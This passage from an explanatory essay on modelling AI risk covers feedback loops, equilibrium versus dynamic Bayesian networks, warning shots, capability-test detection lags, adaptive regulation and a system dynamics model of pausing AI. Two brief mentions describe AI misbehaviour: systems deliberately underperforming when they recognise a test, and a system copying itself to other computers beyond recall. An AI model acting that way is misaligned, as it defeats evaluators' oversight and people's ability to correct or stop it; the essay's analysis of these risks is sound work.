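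This process treats influence as symmetrical. Once the group's parents are known, fixing a variable has the same effect on the rest of the group as observing it. In the balancing example, a chain graph would therefore predict that imposing stricter rules brings more incidents, because the two occur together in the data. A line between two variables can represent rivals who imitate each other, but not a loop in which incidents lead to stricter rules and stricter rules reduce incidents. Teh and colleagues also warn that a different process with the same equilibrium can respond differently to an intervention, or have no equilibrium afterwards.

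Dependency networks allow cycles but still use arrows and give each variable a table of probabilities given its parents. Gibbs sampling produces the answers. *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues, 2013) uses them to predict people's preferences. The tables may contradict one another, but *Heckerthoughts* (2023), a retrospective by the method's inventor, explains that this rarely matters with a large data set because all the tables come from the same data and so nearly agree.

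Tables for AI risk usually come from expert judgement, so they may contradict each other. With the contradictory tables for rules and incidents given at the beginning, Gibbs sampling settles at a 52% chance of strict rules and a 44% chance of an incident. But the chance of both together is about 10% right after the sampler draws the incident and 35% right after it draws the rules. The 10% refers to the rules before the incident and the 35% to the rules after it, so the sampler in effect restores the dates that the diagram left out.

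### Intervening before or after the process settles

*Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) showed that intervening on a feedback process and then letting it settle can give a different answer from letting it settle first and then intervening on the resulting equilibrium model.

A standard example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Deeper water drains faster, so the level rises until the outflow equals the inflow. At this equilibrium, the inflow determines the outflow, and the depth must be whatever produces that outflow. In a causal graph drawn from the equilibrium equations, depth is therefore an effect of outflow and affects nothing itself. This graph implies that bailing out water to keep the bath half as deep would not change the outflow through the drain, but in a real bath the outflow would fall.

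Suppose there would be 100 AI incidents a year without rules, and each unit of strictness prevents one. A regulator tightens the rules whenever there are more than 20 incidents a year and loosens them when there are fewer, so strictness settles at 80. If more capable AI raises the number of incidents without rules to 150, strictness eventually reaches 130 and incidents return to 20. If a government had instead frozen strictness at 80, there would have been 70 incidents a year. The rules still look useless in data from years when strictness has settled, because those years have 20 incidents at every level of strictness.

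The mistake comes from redrawing the arrows. The settled equations are "incidents = 150 − strictness" and "incidents = 20". The second belongs to the regulator because it describes when the regulator stops adjusting. An analyst who keeps track of this deletes the second equation when freezing the rules, and the first then gives the correct 70. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) uses this distinction to reconcile Dash's result with later proofs that the order makes no difference. Those proofs keep each equation attached to its variable, while Dash's procedure also derives a new graph. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) also shows that the order doesn't matter for one well-behaved class of dynamic models.

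Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disputes Dash's conclusion that we should distrust causal models inferred from equilibrium data. Weinberger argues that fixing a variable and letting it vary freely require two incompatible models, neither of which is better in general. On this view, a model can be adequate even if it mispredicts the effect of fixing a particular variable. That may be acceptable when the variable is the depth of water in a bathtub, but it is harder to accept in AI regulation, where the rules are the variable that governments want to set.

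Some interventions leave a system with no equilibrium. If somebody holds a bath's outflow below its inflow, for example, the water rises until it spills over. Dash and Druzdzel (2001) proved that a general class of equilibrium models always contains variables for which intervening has this effect.

### Which AI risk variables settle

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) gives mathematical support for reading an equilibrium model as a description of a process that settles quickly compared with its surroundings. Most of the important variables in AI risk do not settle that quickly, so this reading does not fit them.

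Equilibrium models are poorly suited to catastrophe because it is irreversible. Suppose the hazard, the probability of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet, is always 1%. The risk over ten years is then about 9.6%, but the equilibrium probability is 100% because the process settles only once catastrophe has happened. The equilibrium probability would also be 100% if the hazard were 0.1%, so an equilibrium model can't distinguish a policy that cuts the hazard by nine tenths from one that does nothing.

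AI capabilities don't reach an equilibrium because they keep growing, and this affects everything that responds to them. Suppose the number of incidents that would happen without rules rises by 50 every year, and the regulator in the last example tightens the rules each year by half of the excess over 20. Incidents then level off at 120 a year, because the regulator is always responding to last year's AI, but the equilibrium model still gives 20. If the regulator made the same correction every week, incidents would stay at about 22 a year and the model would be nearly right.

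Real legislation usually takes much longer than a week. If a law needs four years to take effect and catastrophe comes in the third, the strictness the rules would eventually have reached does not affect the outcome. Racing may not settle in time either, particularly if one developer gains a decisive lead while the others are still reacting.

An equilibrium reading is more plausible for fast market reactions within a single period. For example, the price of computing power and the amount developers buy affect each other, and if the model's periods last a year, both may settle within weeks. The same could be true of the prices rival companies charge for access to their models, or of how criminals divide their efforts between phishing and other fraud when email filters improve. The modeller still needs evidence that the adjustment finishes within the period, because a shortage of chips can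 last for years.

Where it does finish, a modeller can simplify the model using a method from Bongers, Forré and colleagues. If the variables in a loop have exactly one solution for any inputs from outside the loop, the modeller can remove them and substitute their solution into the remaining equations. Predictions about the remaining variables stay the same, including the effects of interventions on them. A yearly model could keep the amount of computing power that developers buy and drop its price, but it could then no longer represent a government that caps the price.

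## Dynamic Bayesian networks: the same variables in successive periods

AI capabilities keep growing and catastrophe is irreversible, so a model of AI risk has to track events over time instead of solving for an equilibrium. A dynamic Bayesian network does this with a copy of each variable for every period. Arrows may connect variables within a period or run from one period to a later one, but never to an earlier one. As long as the arrows within each period form no cycle, the whole network is acyclic, and the joint probability is still the product of the conditional probabilities. Paul Dagum and colleagues at Stanford developed these networks in the early 1990s, and engineers have since used them in speech recognition and robotics.

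### A starting distribution and a table that repeats

*Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks* (Friedman, Murphy and Russell, 2013) builds a dynamic Bayesian network from two smaller networks. A prior network gives the probabilities for the initial period. A transition network gives each variable's probabilities in one period, conditional on its parents in that period and the one before. The modeller "unrolls" the network by adding a copy of the transition network for each further period.

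This construction makes two assumptions. The future depends on the past only through the current period (the Markov assumption), and the transition probabilities stay the same from period to period. The probability of a whole history, from period 0 to period T, is then

P(x[0], …, x[T]) = P(x[0]) × the product, over t from 0 to T − 1, of P(x[t+1] | x[t]).

Each factor P(x[t+1] | x[t]) is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each variable.

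The initial period needs its own network because the model leaves out what happened before it. If the model starts in 2027, earlier incidents will have helped to shape the rules already in force. Strict rules and dangerous AI may therefore already tend to occur together, even if the transition network doesn't link them within a single period.

### Incidents and rules, unrolled

The two tables that were inconsistent in the cyclic diagram become consistent once their variables are assigned to periods. In each period, an incident has probability 0.2 if the rules set in the previous period were strict and 0.7 if they were lax. Legislators then set the rules for the next period, which are strict with probability 0.8 after an incident and 0.3 otherwise. One arrow runs from the rules set in the previous period to this period's incident, and another runs from this period's incident to the rules set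 in this period.

All the numbers in this example and the ones that follow are illustrative. If the rules are lax at the start, the first period has a 0.7 chance of an incident. The chance that it ends with strict rules is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the chance of an incident in the second period is 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.375. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Period | Probability of an incident | Probability of strict rules afterwards |
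|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.528 |
| 4 | 0.436 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 0.441 | 0.521 |
| Eventually | 0.440 | 0.520 |

The incident probability overshoots 0.44 and then converges to it, as one would expect of a balancing loop with a delay. An incident raises the chance of strict rules by 0.5, and strict rules lower the chance of the next incident by 0.5. Each period, the probability therefore moves to the other side of 0.44, at a quarter of its previous distance.

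Gibbs sampling gave the same 44% and 52% for the cyclic diagram, because drawing incidents and rules in turn amounts to unrolling the loop. The unrolled network also shows how the probabilities reach those values over successive periods, and it can be used to calculate the probability of a particular history. For example, the probability of an incident in the first period, followed by strict rules and then no incident in the second period, is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448. Over five periods there are 1,024 possible histories, and four conditional probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of each one.

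### Adding a catastrophe

To model catastrophe, the modeller adds a variable that becomes true when catastrophe happens and stays true from then on. Its transition table contains the hazard, here measured per period rather than per year.

Suppose the hazard is 5% under lax rules and 1% under strict ones. The rules start out lax. Each lax period that humanity survives has a 30% chance of an incident that makes the rules permanently strict, starting in the next period.

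The first period carries a 5% risk. With probability 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, humanity survives it and the rules stay lax, and with probability 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 it survives and the rules become strict. The second period therefore adds 0.665 × 5% + 0.285 × 1%, or about 3.6%. The next three periods add 2.7%, 2.1% and 1.6%, for a total of 15.0% over the five periods.

A response lag changes the result considerably:

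| When strict rules take effect | Risk of catastrophe over five periods |
|---|---|
| From the start, without waiting for an incident | 4.9% |
| In the period after the incident | 15.0% |
| One period later than that | 17.7% |
| Two periods later | 19.9% |
| Three periods later | 21.6% |
| Never | 22.6% |

An immediate response reduces the risk by 7.6 percentage points, while a response two periods late reduces it by only 2.7. Even with an immediate response, the risk is three times as high as it is under strict rules from the start. A third of the remaining risk falls in the first period, before any incident could have prompted a response, and sometimes no incident occurs in time to prompt one.

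The risk depends on how the lags are distributed as well as on their average. In the fourth row, every law takes effect exactly two periods late, and the risk is 19.9%. If each pending law instead has a one-in-three chance of taking effect in any given period, the average lag is still two periods, but the risk is 18.5%. Laws that take effect sooner lower the risk by more than later ones raise it, because a law four periods late is no worse over this horizon than one ten periods late.

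The dynamic network calculates the risk for every lag from the same hazards and incident probability, whereas a static model would need a new estimate for each lag.

### When a warning shot is good news

People disagree about whether a warning shot should make us more or less worried. Such an incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also cause people to make AI safer. A dynamic network can include both effects, and which effect is larger depends on how people respond to the incident.

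*Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks* (2021) describes dynamic networks that combine static variables with variables that have a copy for every period. A static variable could represent which of two equally likely worlds is the real one, which never changes and which nobody can observe directly. In the dangerous world, the hazard is 9% per period, and each period survived has a 50% chance of an incident. In the mild world, the figures are 1% and 10%.

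If humanity survives the first period and there was an incident, the probability of the dangerous world rises to 0.91 × 0.5 / (0.91 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1), or 82%. If there was no incident, it falls to 34%. Now compare a society that never responds with one in which the first incident, whenever it comes, cuts the hazard to a fifth from the next period on:

| Risk over the next four periods | After an incident in period one | After no incident in period one |
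|---|---|---|
| Society never responds | 26.5% | 13.2% |
| Society responds to the first incident | 5.9% | 8.8% |

An incident doubles the risk in the society that never responds but lowers it by a third in the society that responds, even though the dangerous world has become much more likely. In the responsive society, the risk is higher after a quiet first period because the protection hasn't started yet.

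An analyst who doesn't know which society this is can average the two rows, weighting each by its probability. The risk is then lower after an incident than without one only if the probability that society responds is above about 82%. If the response only halves the hazard, the risk is 14.2% after an incident and 10.5% without one, even when a response is certain.

So people who accept the same facts about an incident can consistently draw opposite conclusions from it. Arguing about how alarming the incident was won't settle the matter if they actually disagree about what governments will do next.

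Society's response to accidents is what reduces the risk, and something harmless could prompt the same response, so the calculation gives no reason to hope for accidents. If a convincing laboratory demonstration led to the same measures after the first period in both worlds, the risk over the next four periods would be 3.8%, compared with 7.9% if society waited for real incidents. The demonstration is an intervention because somebody stages it whichever world is real, so it provides no evidence about which one is.

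### Danger that nobody sees directly

In the two-world example, the danger is a hidden variable, and incidents are noisy evidence about it. Safety tests are another source of evidence. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what such tests would reveal as AI systems become more dangerous.

Their model puts danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. An AI system has a true danger level y, and evaluators have tests aimed at different levels. They take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. How closely they test near each level u is the test sensitivity r(u), and the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some value ŷ is

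exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y.

With a constant sensitivity k, this is exp(−k(y − ŷ)). If the true level is 2 units above a danger threshold, the chance that the tests have found nothing above the threshold is 37% when k is 0.5 and about 2% when k is 2.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and let danger rise by one unit per period. With the more sensitive tests, evaluators notice the crossing half a period late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they notice it 1.5 periods late and have just under a 10% chance of missing it altogether. If sensitivity collapses to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had funded tests of the most dangerous abilities, the chance of a miss rises to about 10% for the more sensitive tests and 40% for the less sensitive ones.

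The average lag for the worse tests falls in this last case, from 1.5 periods to 1.27, because the average covers only the crossings that evaluators notice and many that they would have noticed late are no longer counted. A government that judged its tests by how promptly past warnings arrived could mistake such a fall for an improvement.

If evaluators concentrated all their tests above the threshold, they would badly underestimate the danger while it was still rising, and everyone would be unprepared when the warning came. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also expect competition to erode testing. In their simulation, developers fund tests generously at first, then cut back under market pressure. The estimates stay accurate for a while because the early tests still cover the current systems,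 but they fall far behind the actual danger just after systems cross the threshold.

A modeller can include all this in a dynamic network by giving the danger level a copy in every period, with one arrow to its next copy and another to that period's test results. The rules depend on the test results because legislators can't see the danger itself. The detection lag therefore adds to the time it takes to pass a law.

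The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that a test result continues to hold for later systems. Real AI systems might underperform on purpose when they recognise a test, which would lower the test's sensitivity where it matters most. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI systems, and concluded that sensitivities are hard to infer from them. Their figures show how testing can fail, but can't be used to estimate how likely current tests are to fail.

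### Keeping track of a belief

An analyst monitoring a hidden variable needs a belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything observed so far. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) describes how to update it in two steps. The analyst uses the transition table to carry the old belief forward one period, then adjusts it for the new observations with Bayes' rule.

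In the two-world example, the analyst's belief in the dangerous world starts at 50% and rises to 82% after the incident. If nobody responds and a quiet period follows, it drops to 70%. The analyst can then discard the observations, because the 70% already includes all their evidence about which world is real.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply the same idea to monitoring one deployed AI system. Their model has three slowly changing hidden states, for the risks from the system's data, hardware and algorithms, and one fast-changing state for its ordinary behaviour. When the system behaves differently from the prediction, the model updates its estimates of the three risks, and the operator's controls restrict whichever component looks responsible. This is a complete feedback loop from observation to regulation, but it doesn't include legislators or rival companies. Banerjee and Raju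 acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to determine how much each component contributes.

### Giving the regulator a decision

So far the regulator's response has been a forecast, in which strict rules follow an incident either with probability 0.8 or with certainty after a lag. A modeller who wants to advise the regulator can replace the probability table for that response with a decision node, a variable whose value someone chooses after seeing certain other variables. The regulator chooses after seeing incidents and test results, and the choice affects later hazards.

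The general framework is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by sets of states, actions and observations; the probabilities of moving between states under each action; the probability of each observation; and a reward for each action in each state. The paper's opening example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot can't plan a fixed route, so its plan specifies an action for each belief it might hold about its location.

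Adaptive governance has the same form. Suppose the regulator in the two-world example chooses once, at the end of the first period, whether to cut the hazard to a fifth of its level for the next four periods. Suppose also that the measures needed would harm society as much as 15 percentage points of catastrophe risk. They would reduce the risk from 31.4% to 7.0% in the dangerous world and from 3.9% to 0.8% in the mild world, so they are worth the harm only in the dangerous one. If the regulator doesn't know which world it is in, acting is better on balance when the probability of the dangerous world is above 56%.

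A regulator who knows only that humanity survived the first period puts that probability at 48% and does nothing, for an expected loss of 17.1 points. A regulator who also knows whether there was an incident acts if the probability is 82% and does nothing if it is 34%, which lowers the expected loss to 15.5 points. A perfect test of which world is real would lower it to 12.6 points. The incident record is therefore worth 1.6 points and the perfect test 4.5. A modeller can calculate the value of a better but imperfect test in the same way.

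If the regulator can choose again each period, some actions are worth taking for what they reveal. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most do both. A robot may stop to read a sign, but it also learns something when it crashes into a dead end. A mandatory audit both delays a release and reveals how dangerous the system is. Allowing the release also provides information, but the system may cause harm in the process.

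*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) works out a policy for a regulator in this position. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or harmful, and it can't scale back down. The company and the regulator both learn more as deployment grows and time passes, but the company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale in each period and changes with what the regulator has learned.

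Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right cap gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company privately knows and however much its preferences diverge from society's within the class they consider. The regulator calculates the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge. The cap limits a company that wants to go faster. A company that chooses to go slower does so to stay free to react to bad news, and in their model this caution never makes society worse off. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is also the only policy that gives the best guaranteed outcome and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

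Related models also tie the pace to what people have learned. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the policy that does best in the worst case is a quota that varies with the regulator's beliefs. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that gradual adoption is best for society when people can learn about the risks over time. All three models require the regulator to start with probabilities for good and bad outcomes, and none provides a basis for choosing them.

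### How many numbers the network needs

Jackson and colleagues warn that giving variables dates adds parameters. For ten yes-or-no variables, a single table of the chance of moving from each combination of values to every other would be impractical, with more than a million entries. If each variable has at most three parents, the transition tables need no more than 80 numbers in total. The same tables apply to every transition, so adding periods doesn't increase that total.

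Giving each variable three more parents from the previous period raises the number of probabilities from 80 to 640, which is too many to ask of any panel of experts. Friedman and colleagues mention alternatives to full tables that need fewer numbers. One is the noisy-OR, in which each parent has its own chance of producing the effect, independently of the others. A variable with six parents then needs six numbers instead of 64. The noisy-OR suits an incident that could have any of several causes, but not measures that only work in combination, such as a reporting rule and an agency to enforce it.

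Reusing one table in every period is harder to justify for AI than for most subjects. A hazard of 5% under lax rules may be reasonable for this year's systems and far too low for those of five years from now. The modeller can address this by adding the cause of the change as a variable. If each period includes a variable for AI capability, with an arrow to the hazard, the table can stay the same while the hazard rises. The modeller then has to estimate the hazard for levels of capability that nobody has observed.

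### Variables that become entangled

A network with few arrows can still be hard to calculate with. Boyen and Koller give an example in which all the variables start out independent and each has only a few connections. Every variable depends on every other by the third period, or by the second if there are observations. The belief state then needs a probability for every combination of values, about a million for 20 yes-or-no variables and a billion for 30.

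The analyst can approximate by dividing the variables into groups, storing a separate belief for each group, and ignoring the dependence between groups. Each update makes the groups dependent again, so the analyst removes the dependence again after each one. *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs* (2013) describes a more drastic version that stores a separate belief for each variable.

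Boyen and Koller prove that the errors stay bounded over many periods, because randomness in the process gradually reduces the influence of its starting state. The mixing rate, which measures this effect, is the smallest share of probability that any two states' next-period distributions have in common. If it is 0.3, each transition shrinks the error by at least 30%. In two practical monitoring tasks, their method was orders of magnitude faster than exact calculation and only slightly less accurate.

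Models of AI catastrophe are a bad fit for this guarantee. In the example above, a dangerous world never becomes a mild one, so the two have no future states in common. The mixing rate is therefore zero, and the theorem guarantees no shrinkage. The obvious grouping, which stores beliefs about the world separately from beliefs about the rules, would also lose the information that strict rules are more common in the dangerous world, where more incidents prompt them.

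For most questions about AI risk this hardly matters, because the networks are small or the analyst only needs a forecast. A spreadsheet can solve the examples here exactly, since they have only a handful of states. For a larger network, a computer can simulate thousands of histories, drawing each variable at random in order of time, and count how many include a catastrophe. With 10,000 histories, an estimate of 15% has a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points, however the variables depend on each other. Simulation requires many more histories when the analyst wants to condition on something rare, such as a particular sequence of incidents, because few histories will match it.

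### Memory and the length of a period

Under the Markov assumption, a model can represent slow legislation only if it records whether a law is pending and how long it will take to come into force. If an incident brings strict rules three periods later, knowing that the rules are lax now is not enough to predict the next period's rules. For the two-period delay in the catastrophe example, "lax" becomes three states (no law pending, two periods of delay left, one period left). With "strict", the model has four states for the rules instead of two.

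Anything in the past that affects the future, such as public trust or the number of recent incidents, can be handled this way, by making it a variable in the present. Each addition makes the network larger, however, and the software won't flag a variable that the modeller has left out. Friedman and colleagues add that a process can satisfy the assumption even when its observable part doesn't. In their example, the recorded speed and lane of a car on a motorway at one moment aren't enough to predict what it will do next. Incident counts have the same limitation when the underlying danger is hidden. The modeller can include the hidden variable, but must then infer its value.

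The length of a period is also an assumption about how fast people can react. In the catastrophe example, strict rules take effect in the period after the incident. If periods are years, a government that could act within weeks still has to wait until the next year. Converting the same annual probabilities to months lets it act the following month, which lowers the five-year risk from 15.0% to 13.5% without any change in AI or the government's intentions.

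The conversion is simple if the modeller treats hazards as rates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds up the monthly rates, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A rate of 0.01 a month therefore adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. Conversely, an annual probability of 5% corresponds to a rate of about 0.0043 a month.

Shorter periods require more copies of each variable, but the copies can share the same probability tables, so the number of estimates need not grow. Modelers can test whether a period is short enough by halving it and checking whether the answer changes. If parts of the system change at very different speeds, a continuous-time model with explicit delays may be more convenient.

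### Response probabilities that nobody has measured

The drawbacks above all have technical remedies, but the risk estimate also depends on the chance that a warning shot leads to effective rules, which nobody has measured for AI. In the catastrophe example, the 30% combines the chance of an incident with the assumption that every incident brings strict rules. If only half of them do, the risk rises from 15.0% to 18.2%.

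Even the direction of the response is open to dispute. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a warning shot on its own would barely affect a winner-take-all race. In its model, fear of disaster makes leading and following less attractive by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the decision to race. If each side believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the warning makes both speed up. A dynamic network can represent this by changing an entry in the table. If an incident permanently raises the hazard from 5% to 8%, the five-period risk is 27.9%, compared with 22.6% if there is no reaction.

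Nobody knows the chance that a warning shot would prompt a response, but a static estimate such as Carlsmith's 40% depends on it as much as the dynamic model does. The dynamic model lets an analyst work out how high that chance would have to be to change the conclusion. In this example, the warning shot is good news only if the chance is above 82%, so someone who thinks it is between 20% and 60% doesn't need a more precise figure. Records of how governments reacted to past accidents can also narrow the range.

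Gan applies this approach to another unmeasured quantity, how much protection safety research provides. In his model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard and to limit how far AI development falls behind schedule, and must commit to the rules before learning how productive the research is. Gan fits a central value to forecasters' judgements and calculates that the regulator can keep both promises only if the true productivity is at least 57% of that value. A regulator who can't rule out a lower figure shouldn't make both promises, even though the central estimate would allow it.

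## System dynamics models of AI and regulation

System dynamics represents feedback with quantities that rise and fall continuously, whereas a dynamic Bayesian network moves forward period by period and needs a probability table for each variable. Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at MIT in the 1950s after studying why a manufacturer kept swinging between hiring and layoffs, and people have since applied it to cities, epidemics and climate policy.

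### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the computing power that AI developers own. Flows add to it, as when developers buy new chips, or reduce it, as when old chips wear out. A stock changes only through its flows, so it can't change instantly. If a government stopped all chip sales tomorrow, developers would still have the chips they had already bought.

A loop forms when a flow depends on a stock. For example, more computing power brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Modellers usually sketch such loops in a causal loop diagram, where each arrow has a plus sign if the two variables move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. The diagram shows which loops exist but not which is stronger. To run a simulation, the modeller also needs an equation for every flow, a starting value for every stock and a length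 for every delay. According to *Human-guided, AI-accelerated system dynamics via pipeline algebra*, a dissertation on automating this work with language models, few engineers use the method because these steps take so much labour and skill.

Delays can be abrupt or gradual. A bill that spends two years in a legislature has no effect for two years and then its full effect. Public perception usually adjusts gradually. Suppose harm from AI jumps from 20 to 100 on some scale, and perceived harm closes a twelfth of the remaining gap each month. Perceived harm reaches about 72 after a year and 90 after two.

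A system dynamics model needs no special treatment for cycles. The computer calculates the flows from the current stocks, moves a small step forward in time, updates the stocks and repeats. The result resembles a dynamic Bayesian network with very short time steps, in which every conditional probability table gives one outcome a probability of 1.

That certainty is the method's main disadvantage for estimating risk, because one run produces one future and no probabilities. To get probabilities, the modeller runs the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) include a paper on adding such runs to a browser-based modelling program. The modeller then has to estimate distributions and correlations, as with a Bayesian network. Learning from evidence is also more awkward than with a Bayesian network, which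 can calculate how likely it is that the rules were lax, given that an incident happened. A system dynamics modeller has to search for the runs that match what happened.

Simulation is still rare in AI governance. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) notes that none of the major governance frameworks systematically simulates the effects of regulation, so policymakers learn how companies will adapt only after imposing the rules. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) describes how companies may split up or rebrand a product to keep it out of a "high-risk" category, or move the work to another country. Compliance then rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz values simulation for revealing such side effects in advance, not for its predictions.

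### A model of pausing AI

AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which teams spend three months on AI safety projects. *AI Safety Camp 11* describes an early 2026 project to map routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, without assuming that a treaty would be the best intervention. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, presents the resulting model, which links AI capabilities, public harm and regulation.

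The team first tried to build the model directly in Insight Maker, a web-based simulation program, but the detailed parts they made didn't connect. They then described in plain English the feedback loops they thought mattered. Some members looked for research that supported or contradicted these descriptions, while others turned them into diagrams and eventually into equations. To keep the model manageable, they included a variable only if it helped to complete a loop that was relevant to limiting AI capabilities and had some support in research.

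The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market. It feeds into "perception", which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception feeds into "response", where public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international rules. These rules feed back into reality by restricting the growth of capabilities.

Four groups of causes drive the model's behaviour:

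- Capabilities reinforce themselves, because each advance provides better research tools and attracts investment.
- Safety research also benefits from better AI, which gives researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study. But the same advances make the systems they need to control more powerful.
- Growing capabilities cause present harm and raise the risk of losing control. Both increase public grievance, which leads to rules that slow capabilities down.
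- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into rules, and companies with a stake in AI obstruct it.

The last group includes the reinforcing loop through lobbying, which here is driven by the economy's growing dependence on AI. WillPetillo and colleagues think the prevailing public story about AI strengthens or weakens this loop. If people see AI mainly as a contest between countries, safety rules lose support. Voluntary commitments can also make binding rules seem unnecessary, and companies can reduce political pressure by redefining "safety" to mean minor problems.

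Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. A capabilities value of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, and the team warns that many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that level. The model is therefore least reliable under the conditions in which people worry most about catastrophe.

The scales also require smooth variables, so the model replaces separate incidents with an "incident rate", which behaves like average harm per unit of time. WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial, because public anger usually follows major events that make headlines at unpredictable times.

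An example with invented numbers shows why the simplification matters. Suppose public grievance halves every year, and a legislature acts only when grievance exceeds 5. One disaster that adds 10 units keeps grievance above 5 for a year. If the same 10 units arrive evenly over ten years, grievance never rises above about 1.4, so the legislature never acts. A smooth rate also hides the possibility of a catastrophe before any warning shot, which accounted for much of the remaining risk in the dynamic network with a catastrophe.

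### Loss and delay between harm and rules

The team's main finding is that many steps separate an advance in AI from a rule that restrains it, and each step weakens the signal and adds delay. For example, experts may be alarmed but too defeatist to speak up, and employees who know about a danger may lack whistleblower protection. Some developments are also hard to undo by the time rules arrive. An openly released model is hard to recall, and an AI system that copies itself to other computers could be impossible to recall.

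The losses compound from step to step. If a signal has to pass through public awareness, grievance, political pressure, legislation and enforcement, and each step passes on 70% of what it receives, only 17% gets through. Skipping one step raises this to 24%. If one step instead doubles the signal, 48% gets through.

WillPetillo and colleagues think transparency laws that seem too weak to matter, such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act in the United States, could be important if they help governments respond much faster to later incidents. They consider amplification even more important. This could happen if the public reacts more strongly than an incident alone would justify, perhaps because of what it implies about the future, or if politicians do more than voters demand.

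These conclusions follow from the model's structure, not from measurements. The team left a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the inputs across reasonable ranges to see whether the results hold, for future work, citing limited time and tools. Insight Maker has a function for this, which a demonstration model in its *Systems KeLE* uses, though it may not have suited a model this complex. Without such an analysis, it is hard to support the claim that the speed and transparency of incident response are among the variables with the most leverage, because that claim compares the sizes of different variables' effects.

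The team also corrected the model by reconsidering the logic behind results they found implausible. This can catch mistakes, but it means that a plausible result is not independent evidence for the model.

Critics of system dynamics object that putting numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that being specific is different from being confident. When they made assumptions precise enough to calculate with, they noticed problems they had overlooked and identified more known unknowns. They regard the causal diagram as the main product and the graphs mostly as a check on its consistency.

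This is a good answer for the people who build the model, but someone who only sees a smooth line on a graph may still take it for a forecast. A band of results from thousands of runs would show the uncertainty, but producing one requires the analysis that the team left out.

### How strong the response has to be

The project's clearest result comes from a much smaller model with two quantities, a self-reinforcing "capacity" and a "limiter" that responds to it. The gap between them drives the growth of both. WillPetillo and colleagues report that the outcome depends on the ratio of the rate at which the gap turns into new limits to the rate at which it turns into new capacity. Capacity grows exponentially if the ratio is below 1, grows linearly if it is exactly 1, and levels off if it is above 1. The other inputs change only the timing and the final level.

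The post describes this behaviour in words. The following equations are a reconstruction that reproduces it, and the team's own equations may differ. Let C be capacity, L the limiter and g = C − L the gap:

C′ = a(C − L)

L′ = k(C − L)

The prime marks a rate of change. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

g′ = (a − k)g.

If k is smaller than a, the gap grows exponentially and so does capacity. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity rises at a steady rate. If k is larger, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off. With no limits at the start, capacity settles at k/(k − a) times its initial level, which is twice that level when k is 2a and eleven times when k is 1.1a. A response that is barely strong enough stops the growth, though perhaps not at a safe level.

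Near the boundary, running the model once with the average value of k can make the response look adequate when it may not be. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.8a or 1.6a. With the average, 1.2a, capacity levels off at six times its initial level. In repeated runs with the two possible values, capacity levels off at about 2.7 times its initial level in half the runs and never levels off in the other half.

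### How fast the response has to be

In the two equations, limits respond to the gap immediately. A calculation that isn't part of the camp's model shows what happens if they respond to the gap as it was T months earlier:

g′(t) = a g(t) − k g(t − T).

The response must still be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed a. But strength is no longer enough, because limits based on old information can arrive too late and then overshoot. At the boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow, the gap swings forever without changing size. Substituting such a swing into the equation gives the longest lag at which the gap closes for good:

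T = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

This limit is never longer than 1/a, which is about 1.44 times the doubling time of unrestrained growth. METR estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If capacity grows at that speed, 1/a is about 5.2 months, and the results are:

| Strength of response (k/a) | Longest workable lag | Final capacity, relative to the start |
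|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9 months | 11 times |
| 2 | 3.1 months | 2 times |
| 4 | 1.8 months | 1.3 times |

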